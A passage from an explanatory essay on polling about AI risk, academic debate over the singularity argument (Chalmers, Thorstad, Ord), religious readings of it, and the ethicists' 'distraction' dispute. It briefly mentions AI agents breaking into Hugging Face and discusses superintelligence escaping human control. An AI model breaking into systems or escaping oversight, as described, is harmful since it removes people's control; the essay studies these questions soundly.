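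Sampling error is small compared with these effects. Adding or removing a middle option can change a result by much more than four points, while the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points. The difference presumably comes from weighting, which counts some people's answers more so that the sample resembles the electorate. As a result, the 1,007 voters provide about as much information as a random sample of 545.

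### Whether people know what they are answering

Most of these polls asked about "AI", which means different things to different people. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were named by 29%, and robots or science fiction by 8%. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents, the kind of AI that broke into Hugging Face five months later. When asked whether "AI" might destroy humanity, many people may therefore have been thinking of chatbots like ChatGPT, and a smaller group of science-fiction robots like those in *The Terminator*.

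The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worried mostly about losing his job to driverless trucks. On the subject of control, he brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". He would count as concerned about AI in a poll, but his answer doesn't explain why machines might surpass people.

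A pollster can avoid some of this confusion by supplying a definition. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters that the communications firm Bryson Gillette conducted at the end of September. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of the voters surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

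Everyone was at least answering the same question, but the result measures how voters react to a definition they have just read, not whether they had heard of superintelligence or could explain it the next day. The definition also leaves out the loop. The Future of Life Institute, which used the same firm for its 2025 survey, described public knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep".

Pollsters rarely ask what kind of danger people have in mind. Quinnipiac did, and 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves. Many of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may therefore fear terrorists or governments with powerful tools. That fear is reasonable, but such an attack would not require an intelligence explosion.

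Some answers are not serious. AI Impacts notes that 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents in three surveys agreed that AI was already smarter than humans. It wonders whether surveys on AI attract an unusual number of careless or joking answers. Pollsters know that a few per cent of people will agree with almost anything, including that lizards secretly run the world. Such answers can distort the smallest figures most, such as the 17% who thought that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

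### Giving people time to think

A deliberative poll is designed to estimate what people would think if they knew more. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced reading material. The participants discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the original survey again. A control group answers both times without the discussion, which helps organisers separate its effect from that of events in the news. A citizens' assembly is a smaller group that meets over several weekends and writes recommendations.

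Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method in 2023 for a forum organised by Meta, in which more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. In 2024, the Belgian government convened 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI in general over three weekends. Neither group focused on superintelligence.

A forum on superintelligence would be harder to run, because the organisers would have to write a briefing that both Yudkowsky and Walsh accepted as fair. But the method would suit the subject, because it would provide the random sample and control group that the Harvard event lacked.

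### Whether the concern lasts

The questions that pollsters asked both before and after the September warnings hardly show a rise in concern, even though many Americans followed the warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% expected more harm. On 30 September the figure was 53%. The question is about daily life, so a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

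Opinion on the speed of AI did not change either. In February, 63% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly. In September, 64% told the pollster AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*, a Russian news report, dates the second poll to 24–28 September and gives its sample as 2,140 adults. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. AP-NORC apparently did not, and 35% called the speed about right or too slow, compared with 21% in Pew's poll. People without a firm view seem to have chosen those answers instead of "too fast".

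In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose slightly, from 36% in August to 39% in September. If both samples were about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points.

Over longer periods, concern can fall as well as rise. Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Worry after the release of ChatGPT had partly faded within two years, then returned, especially among young adults. The apparent trend therefore depends on the starting year, with a sharp rise since 2025 but almost no change since 2023.

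Comparing polls with different questions can also create a false trend. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports an earlier Quinnipiac poll in which 54% thought AI would threaten humanity. People in that poll had to choose between AI threatening humanity and helping it, and 31% chose help. In September 2026, someone who expected AI to be mostly helpful could still say they were somewhat concerned, so the difference between 54% and that month's 73% is not good evidence that concern rose by 19 points.

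The best way to find out whether concern lasts is to question the same people repeatedly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of about 1,300 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Both rounds came before the September warnings, so a third could show how many people those warnings made more worried, and a fourth whether they stayed worried.

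## How philosophers and humanities scholars took up the claims

The public learned about the singularity from magazine articles, films and open letters, but academics outside AI research mostly ignored it until about 2009. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) writes that few of Good's colleagues appreciated his article, even though he was an eminent academic. The discussion moved to internet forums, popular books and workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. Chalmers suspects that the idea sounded too speculative for universities.

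A few academics had tried to engage with these claims. Hofstadter organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Bostrom's *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, published in the journal *Futures*, answered five commentators and defended his claim that machines had a substantial chance of outsmarting people within 50 years.

In July 2009, Eden and others ran a track on the singularity at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona, and repeated it in Munich in October 2010. Speakers tried methods of risk assessment and compared a possible AI arms race with the Cold War. Eden reports that none of them thought the risks of AI should be ignored. This is not very surprising, since people who dismissed the subject were unlikely to submit papers on it. The organisers concluded that a proper debate had not yet taken place,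 and started work on a book that would include the critics.

David Chalmers, a philosopher famous for his work on consciousness, had been interested in the singularity since he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory. An invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to write about it for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls Chalmers's paper the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. The anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* reprinted it in 2016. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci was less impressed. After one of Chalmers's talks, he complained in a post on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers read too much science fiction.

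### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers numbered the premises of Good's argument, as philosophers often do, so that an opponent has to choose which one to reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

| | Claim | Main reason | How an opponent can resist |
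|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There will be AI within centuries | The brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it; evolution produced intelligence without any foresight | The brain does something no machine can copy, or evolution was extraordinarily lucky |
| 2 | AI+ will follow within decades | People can usually improve a method that works | Human intelligence happens to be the limit of what we can build |
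| 3 | AI++ will follow within decades | More intelligent systems can design proportionately more intelligent successors | Returns diminish |
| 4 | So there will be AI++ within centuries | Follows from 1 to 3 | Something stops the process |

Chalmers calls anything in the last category a "defeater". It could be a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to build the next machine. He thinks such decisions are the most likely obstacle.

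The second step depends on what he calls an extendible method. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, though Walsh doubts that anyone would improve it soon.

The argument depends mostly on its third step and the "proportionality thesis" behind it, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if that 10% gain halves with each generation, as in Walsh's example, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

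The proportionality thesis does not specify how long a generation takes. To justify the words "within decades", Chalmers also has to assume that the machines run on much faster hardware than brains. A reader who accepts only this thesis should expect superintelligence eventually, but not necessarily a sudden change.

Many scholars also doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers therefore restates the argument for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. An explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of us only if other abilities grew with it, and he finds such growth more plausible for science than for happiness.

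This restatement keeps all the technical content, including a definition, the mechanism and the condition it depends on, and diminishing returns as a serious objection. It also includes Chalmers's uncertainty about timing. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers's argument runs to 59 pages and requires readers to distinguish three kinds of AI, and even academic retellings contain errors. Awret's (2012) introduction to the replies compares people with ants, whereas Chalmers used mice. Prinz (2012) illustrates the second step of the argument with brain simulations that work faster than human brains, but Chalmers had stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence and doubted that better brain simulations would lead to AI+ by themselves.

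### What the commentators did with it

Chalmers and Awret agreed at a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson to invite replies. They received 26 commentaries, enough for two issues of the journal. The contributors included nine philosophers, eight AI researchers, a neuroscientist, a psychiatrist and an economist.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counts about four authors who thought a singularity likely, eleven who were sympathetic, three mild sceptics and seven thorough ones. He had hoped sceptics would say which premise they rejected, but only three of the seven thorough sceptics engaged with the premises in detail.

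Others raised concerns familiar in the humanities, for example that real intelligence requires a body or a culture. Chalmers answers that engineers can give a machine both, and he adds a century to his timetable to allow for this. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI is impossible, but it also implies that simulating a brain may not be enough by itself.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit, as in the 21% example. Chalmers pointed out that his definitions exclude such a series, because each generation must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. Chalmers is formally right, but McDermott can still ask why anyone should expect each generation to improve by that much.

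Chalmers was mildly disappointed that nobody concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks the success of his argument may depend on it, though Awret credits one commentator, Igor Aleksander, with raising diminishing returns. One of the best tests of the thesis came from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley, who replaced the machines in Good's argument with teachers. A "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, which should produce a "teaching explosion", but nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the human brain sets a limit anyway. An advocate of the original argument has to explain why designing AI is different.

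### Thorstad's reply

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputed the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had supported it with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but produced a computer, while the average person produces nothing comparable.

Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so the example cannot show that large returns will continue through many generations. Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with skill in design, assuming that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. "Many" may overstate the number, but a few would be enough for the objection. Both objections seem right to me as criticisms of the example, and Chalmers offers little else in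 support of the thesis.

Thorstad also doubts that growth could stay fast for long. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving at the usual pace only because companies spent far more on research. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

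These figures do not settle the matter, because in an intelligence explosion the number of researchers grows too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists put the two effects together. Let λ stand for how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research, and more efficient AI means more research labour from the same computers, then the exponent in the growth equation dI/dt = c · I^p becomes:

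p = 1 + λ − β

With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, ideas get harder to find but p is still 1.2, enough for explosive growth. With β = 0.9, p is 0.8 and growth does not explode. Thorstad acknowledges that some advocates already include the fishing effect in their models. His demand for strong evidence is still reasonable, since the outcome depends on λ and β, and nobody knows either value well.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, and concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But Ord notes that Elo ratings, which chess uses, are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

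### A book that printed its critics

*Singularity Hypotheses*, the book that grew out of Eden's conference tracks, came out in April 2013, edited by Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. It has 20 chapters in four parts, the last devoted to scepticism. In *The Singularity Hypothesis*, Eden, Moor and colleagues say they wanted contributors to turn the idea into a coherent conjecture that evidence could refute. They also describe the essays as "jargon-free", though the title of one chapter, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", uses a specialist term.

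Unusually, a short rebuttal by a critic follows nearly every essay. The table of contents lists two after Theodore Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", one by Vinge and one by Kurzweil, so enthusiasts served as critics in the sceptical part.

Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that an intelligence explosion may follow soon after human-level AI, and they warn that the resulting systems may destroy what people value unless someone designs them to preserve it. The economist Robin Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, replied that this worry has little to do with machines. He argued that change has been speeding up for most of history and that values change along with it, so people share more and more of their lives with younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. He replaced the machines with "descendants" in a passage about the dangers of AI, and the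 passage still made sense.

Both sides accept that our successors may be more powerful than we are and want different things. They dispute whether AI is a special case, a question the original essay had not made as clear. One reason to think it is a special case is that children inherit human brains and grow up among people, which limits how far their values can drift. Chalmers gives two more reasons in his reply to a similar piece by Hanson, who had suggested that legal contracts could protect the older generation. An AI system far more powerful than people might not need anything they could offer, and might have no reason to obey their laws. The book itself printed no further reply.

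The reviewers the publisher quotes liked the format. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, thought that the responses kept the discussion honest. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey found them highly valuable, but would have liked a discussion of whether the necessary self-improvement might be provably impossible. David Wood of the London Futurists often disagreed with the contributors but still found their thinking useful. These quotations are weak evidence because publishers choose them to sell books.

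Better evidence comes from a reader who later copied Hanson's rebuttal onto an internet forum. This reader did not endorse the rebuttal but remembered it better than any other response in the book, and copied it because people who followed a link to the essay tended not to realise they could scroll down to it at the end of the chapter.

### The singularity as a religion

Popular Science called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", and scholars of religion have developed the comparison much further. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, coined the term "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise it as a belief with four parts:

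1. The world divides into mind and body, and likewise into software and hardware.
2. People suffer because their biological minds learn slowly and their bodies die.
3. A glorious new world of computation will overcome this.
4. People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

Geraci finds the same structure in Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. Revelation also has a similar order of events, with a period of paradise on earth before the final transformation. Geraci's main examples are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined machine intelligence sweeping through the universe as a "Mind Fire".

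The comparison fits those two authors well but Good poorly, because his argument needs neither uploading nor a division between mind and body. Chalmers makes the related point that very few of the theological works discussed in Steinhart's commentary contain anything like machines that design better machines. Religion may have influenced how people imagine the outcome, but this mechanism seems to come from elsewhere.

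Geraci's reading has had critics within religious studies too. In an essay from a 2018 conference in Bedford on AI and the apocalypse, Syed Mustafa Ali objected that Geraci had overlooked race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson praise the criticism as a dramatic contribution.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, make the harsher claim that neither reason nor evidence supports belief in the singularity, so its believers are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. In the LessWrong discussion *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a commenter noticed that the Bringsjords also promise to debunk arguments for the singularity. That conflicts with calling believers fideists, because people who have arguments, even bad ones, are not relying on faith alone.

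In the 2012 symposium, Selmer Bringsjord mainly objected that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, so AI can never lead to AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room for greater intelligence within it. His reply is convincing because the objection works only if superintelligence requires a more powerful class of machine.

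Diane Proudfoot's chapter "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" criticises the hopes that some enthusiasts place in superior beings. The physicist Frank Tipler, for instance, expects an "Omega Point" at the end of the universe that will love us and therefore make us immortal. Steinhart, one of the book's editors, had argued that perfected posthumans would feel obliged to simulate lesser civilisations. Proudfoot objects that both attribute human feelings and duties to beings that would be more like angels. This is a good objection, and it doesn't depend on any similarity between these hopes and religious promises of eternal life.

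### Whether the origin of a belief matters

An idea can resemble religion and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in an extremely dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory because it reminded them of Genesis. Astronomers accepted it after they found the radiation it predicted. A critic likewise has to find a false premise or a gap in the reasoning to reject the argument for an intelligence explosion.

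The origins of a belief matter when people rely on the believer's word. Suppose an enthusiast has a 90% chance of predicting a singularity if one is coming, and also a 90% chance if it is not. The prediction is then no evidence either way. If the enthusiast had only a 30% chance of predicting a singularity when none is coming, the prediction would triple the odds that one is. Evidence that people believe in the singularity because they fear death suggests they are closer to the first case, which is a reason to give their confidence less weight. It does not affect Chalmers's premises, which readers can check without trusting him. The confidence of critics who would dismiss the idea whatever the evidence deserves less weight for the same reason.

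Not everyone regards the comparison with religion as an insult. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) agrees that the singularity is not a religion but considers it compatible with religious views.

### Singularity studies in Japan

In 2013, David Wood wrote that *Singularity Hypotheses* might be the start of a rigorous new field called "Singularity Studies". A field of that name now exists in Japan, though with a different emphasis. Kento Sasano, a social informatician and inventor, heads the Japan Society of Singularity Studies. The society published the preface to a textbook online in September 2024 and an introductory lesson that November.

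Researchers in this field are less interested in whether a singularity will happen than in how society should prepare for very capable AI. They study subjects such as AI ethics, communication between people and AI, and the redesign of social institutions. Lawyers, sociologists and philosophers can therefore do useful work in the field even if they doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible. But students could learn a lot about living with AI without examining the argument that gave the field its name. The field still lacks settled theories, research methods and a curriculum.

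### How long a generation takes

Ord's 2026 paper is an example of a philosopher adding to the theory instead of only judging it. Ord focuses on how long a generation lasts, the question that Chalmers's proportionality thesis leaves open. "Generation time" is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build.

Capability can double faster and faster without ever becoming infinite. It does become infinite at a fixed date if each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the p = 2 case, because doublings of 12, 6, 3 months and so on all fit into 24 months. But if the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, which is 12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4, their total length grows without limit, so there is no such date. Economists' usual equation, with its single exponent p, cannot describe this second kind of growth.

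People living through it might notice little difference at first, since capability would grow a thousandfold in about two years in the first case and about three in the second. The distinction matters more for what happens later, and for anyone tempted to calculate the exact date of a singularity.

Ord shows that growth can reach infinity at a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every generation takes at least a month, capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. People can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. Progress might therefore speed up for a while, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally level off.

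Ord also warns that some measures of AI, such as METR's time horizon, can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An AI system that never failed at the kinds of tasks METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Physicists faced a similar problem with black holes. The equations published in 1916 contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the singularity at the centre.

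Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times (the number of months between one generation of AI and the next), especially for the main stages of training. The public could follow this number without any mathematics. The reports could not prove that an explosion was coming, however, since a few shorter generations are compatible with several kinds of growth.

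## The dispute with AI ethicists over present harms

Ord proposes that AI companies report their generation times, on the assumption that governments should watch for an intelligence explosion. Many researchers in AI ethics think governments should focus instead on the harm AI already does through biased decisions, surveillance, misinformation and the treatment of workers. Their most common objection, known as the distraction argument, is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from these present harms.

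On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days later the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the paper replied through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but criticised its focus on hypothetical risks, which they blamed on longtermism, the view that our actions matter mostly for their effects on the far future. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes co-author Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

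### The argument at its strongest

Attention, research money and legislators' time are limited, and a gripping story can attract more of them than it deserves. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell "wonderful stories" about AGI, which makes the subject easy to talk about but doesn't show that AGI is the greatest risk.

These stories may also help the companies that build AI. In a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", the editors of *Nature* wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). They also thought it fuelled a race between nations and let a narrow group of technologists dominate the debate. Even an executive who sincerely fears superintelligence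 can attract investors by describing it, and can prefer rules for future systems to rules for current products.

The critics give examples of harms they think go unnoticed. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation from 2023, Gebru mentioned people falsely accused of crimes because of face recognition, artists whose work companies had taken as training data, and Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output. One of those workers said five months of the job left him in such a state that he lost his family. Gebru told Time that talk of sentient machines helps to hide such workers. Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* also cites environmental damage, estimating that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024)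 would begin with the power of technology companies, because the pursuit of profit can blind people to bias and exploitation.

### Gebru and Torres on the movements behind AGI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, ask why anyone wants to build AGI. They attribute the desire to seven overlapping movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL.

| Movement | Main idea, as Torres describes it |
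|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance people radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism |
| Singularitarianism | Transhumanism with special emphasis on the singularity |
| Cosmism | Colonise space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | Make human thinking as rational as possible |
| Effective altruism | Do the most good possible |
| Longtermism | Judge actions mainly by their effects on the far future |

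Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper in which AI ethicists argue that the TESCREAL movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, share many members and donors, and retain some of the eugenicists' prejudices, including an obsession with IQ. The ethicists regard the promise of an AGI utopia and the fear of an AGI apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the language of "safety" helps the people building AGI evade accountability.

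Torres compares population figures to explain why longtermists might neglect people alive today. By one estimate, 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future, compared with 1.3 billion now in severe poverty. On those figures, improving humanity's chances by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives. That is hundreds of millions of times the number of people in severe poverty, so someone who accepts this reasoning can justify neglecting almost any present harm.

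But the case for worrying about extinction does not depend on the 10⁵⁸ figure. If the researchers' median estimate of 5% is right, the expected loss among the eight billion people now alive is 400 million lives. The dispute is then about whether 5% is a reasonable estimate. The history of eugenics cannot settle that, just as the comparison with religion could not settle whether a singularity will happen.

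Gebru also said in the Truthdig conversation that two of the most prominent people to raise the alarm, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had not belonged to these movements. She attributed their change of mind to contact with people who did. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the TESCREAL label tells us anything, and some researchers object that it lumps together distinct ideas.

Apart from their argument about distraction, Gebru and Torres consider the attempt to build AGI unsafe in itself. Engineers can test a single-purpose system against its purpose, but nobody can write a full set of tests for a machine meant to do everything. They therefore recommend building well-defined systems instead. This is a good objection, and people who fear superintelligence could largely share it, since they also doubt that existing tests reveal what a general system will do.

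### Four claims that need different evidence

"Distraction" can refer to several different effects.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| News about extinction crowds out news about present harms | Counts of articles and broadcasts over several years |
| People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms | Experiments with readers |
| Money and researchers move away from present harms | Grants and job records, plus an estimate of what donors would otherwise have funded |
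| Lawmakers neglect present harms | Bills, hearings and enforcement |

The evidence on media attention is thin. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew as extinction became a popular topic. However, searches measure readers' interest, not what editors chose to leave out. Trippenbach and colleagues found few searches for "AI extinction", so the topic is unlikely to have drawn much public attention away from other issues.

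### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read only about threats to humanity's existence, another only about immediate problems, and a third only about AI's benefits. The fourth group, a control, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

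Reading headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
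| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A distraction effect would produce negative numbers, and only one of the six is negative. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests, only the +0.18 was clearly more than chance. The −0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, so it deserves more attention than the title suggests. It did not recur in June. The June P value implies that the true effect in that experiment was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, which is consistent with a slight distraction effect but not with one as large as in May.

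In the June experiment, all four groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms could include the end of humanity. Perhaps people rated impact without comparing the categories.

The design has two gaps that matter for the distraction argument. First, participants could rate every danger highly, whereas distraction is about what people neglect when they have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and petition signatures, which are closer to a choice, but the main article concentrates on the ratings. Second, the control group read nothing, so the experiments show the effect of adding articles about extinction, not of replacing other articles with them. If a newspaper prints an article about extinction instead of one about biased algorithms, its readers don't learn about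 the algorithms, even if their general level of concern stays the same.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Some reactions were less careful. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, concludes from the study that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". The study supports this for the opinions of people who have just read some headlines, but it did not examine budgets or laws.

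### Budgets, companies and laws

A person can worry about both present harms and existential risk, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both. Even so, the two sides can disagree about the same budget. Suppose funding for work on existential risk rises from $10 million to $30 million while funding for AI ethics rises from $20 million to $22 million. The ethicists have more money than before, but their share of the combined funding has fallen from 67% to 42%. Showing that one field took money from the other would require knowing what the donors would have done otherwise.

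Swoboda and colleagues give the most systematic analysis of these questions. They split the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, lets companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects would distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

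They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in a year, but think the release of ChatGPT better explains the increase. That is probably right about that year, but it doesn't answer Gebru's longer history. In her account, DeepMind set out to build AGI with money from Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, and Musk and others then founded OpenAI because they feared what a rival might build. If she is right, talk of superintelligence helped to create these companies. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the related point that AGI later became central to their marketing.

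In discussing companies' public statements, Swoboda and colleagues mention whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about future dangers would be unlikely to do that. They also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One governor's choices are weak evidence about lawmakers in general, but they show that concern about catastrophe does not always take priority in legislation.

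Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They concede that there may be some trade-offs, since removing biased text from training data, for instance, might do little to prevent a catastrophe. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, so readers have some reason to check the paper's examples. The paper shows that the critics have not proved their case, but this does not make the critics wrong, because proof would also be missing if nobody had compiled the necessary records.

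*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned against letting exaggerated fears of extinction distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It adds that even this list does not adequately describe the harms people face in the global South.

### Price's reply to Nature

Huw Price answered the *Nature* editors with a rule from safety engineering that he calls "big bang, low bar". Under this rule, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

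Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after NASA officials dismissed engineers' warnings about seals that had become too cold. The managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests a much stricter standard for a technology that might threaten the whole species, such as commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. The researchers' median estimate of 5% is 500,000 times that rate.

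The obvious objection is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Gebru recalls someone telling her more than a decade ago that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made it the most important problem in the world. Price replies that the probabilities now under discussion are far from minuscule and come from leading scientists. This answer is reasonable if those scientists' estimates are at least somewhat reliable, which many ethicists dispute.

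The rule explains why *Nature* should not have dismissed the risk, but not how much money the risk deserves compared with harms already happening. It also assumes that a false alarm does little damage. If the editors are right that talk of an all-powerful machine speeds up a race to build one, a false alarm could be harmful too. Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk, since sensible regulation has to cover both. He is a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so he was defending his own field. *Nature* did print a letter to the editor by Price and a colleague.

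### Checking a sceptic's premises a year later

Some critics think the long-term risk is too speculative to weigh against present harms. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that no empirical evidence supports an intelligence explosion, and that talk of one is an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of power. He divides risks into "observable" ones, such as job losses and bias, and "speculative" ones, such as hostile superintelligence.

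El Louadi's central premise was that no AI system had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. This was still strictly true in 2026. By Anthropic's own figures, AI did none of the company's research without human involvement, and the AI systems in the TasteVal benchmark produced no ideas new to the literature. But he also wrote that humans controlled the relevant choices at every stage. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development under supervision, which weakens that part of his case.

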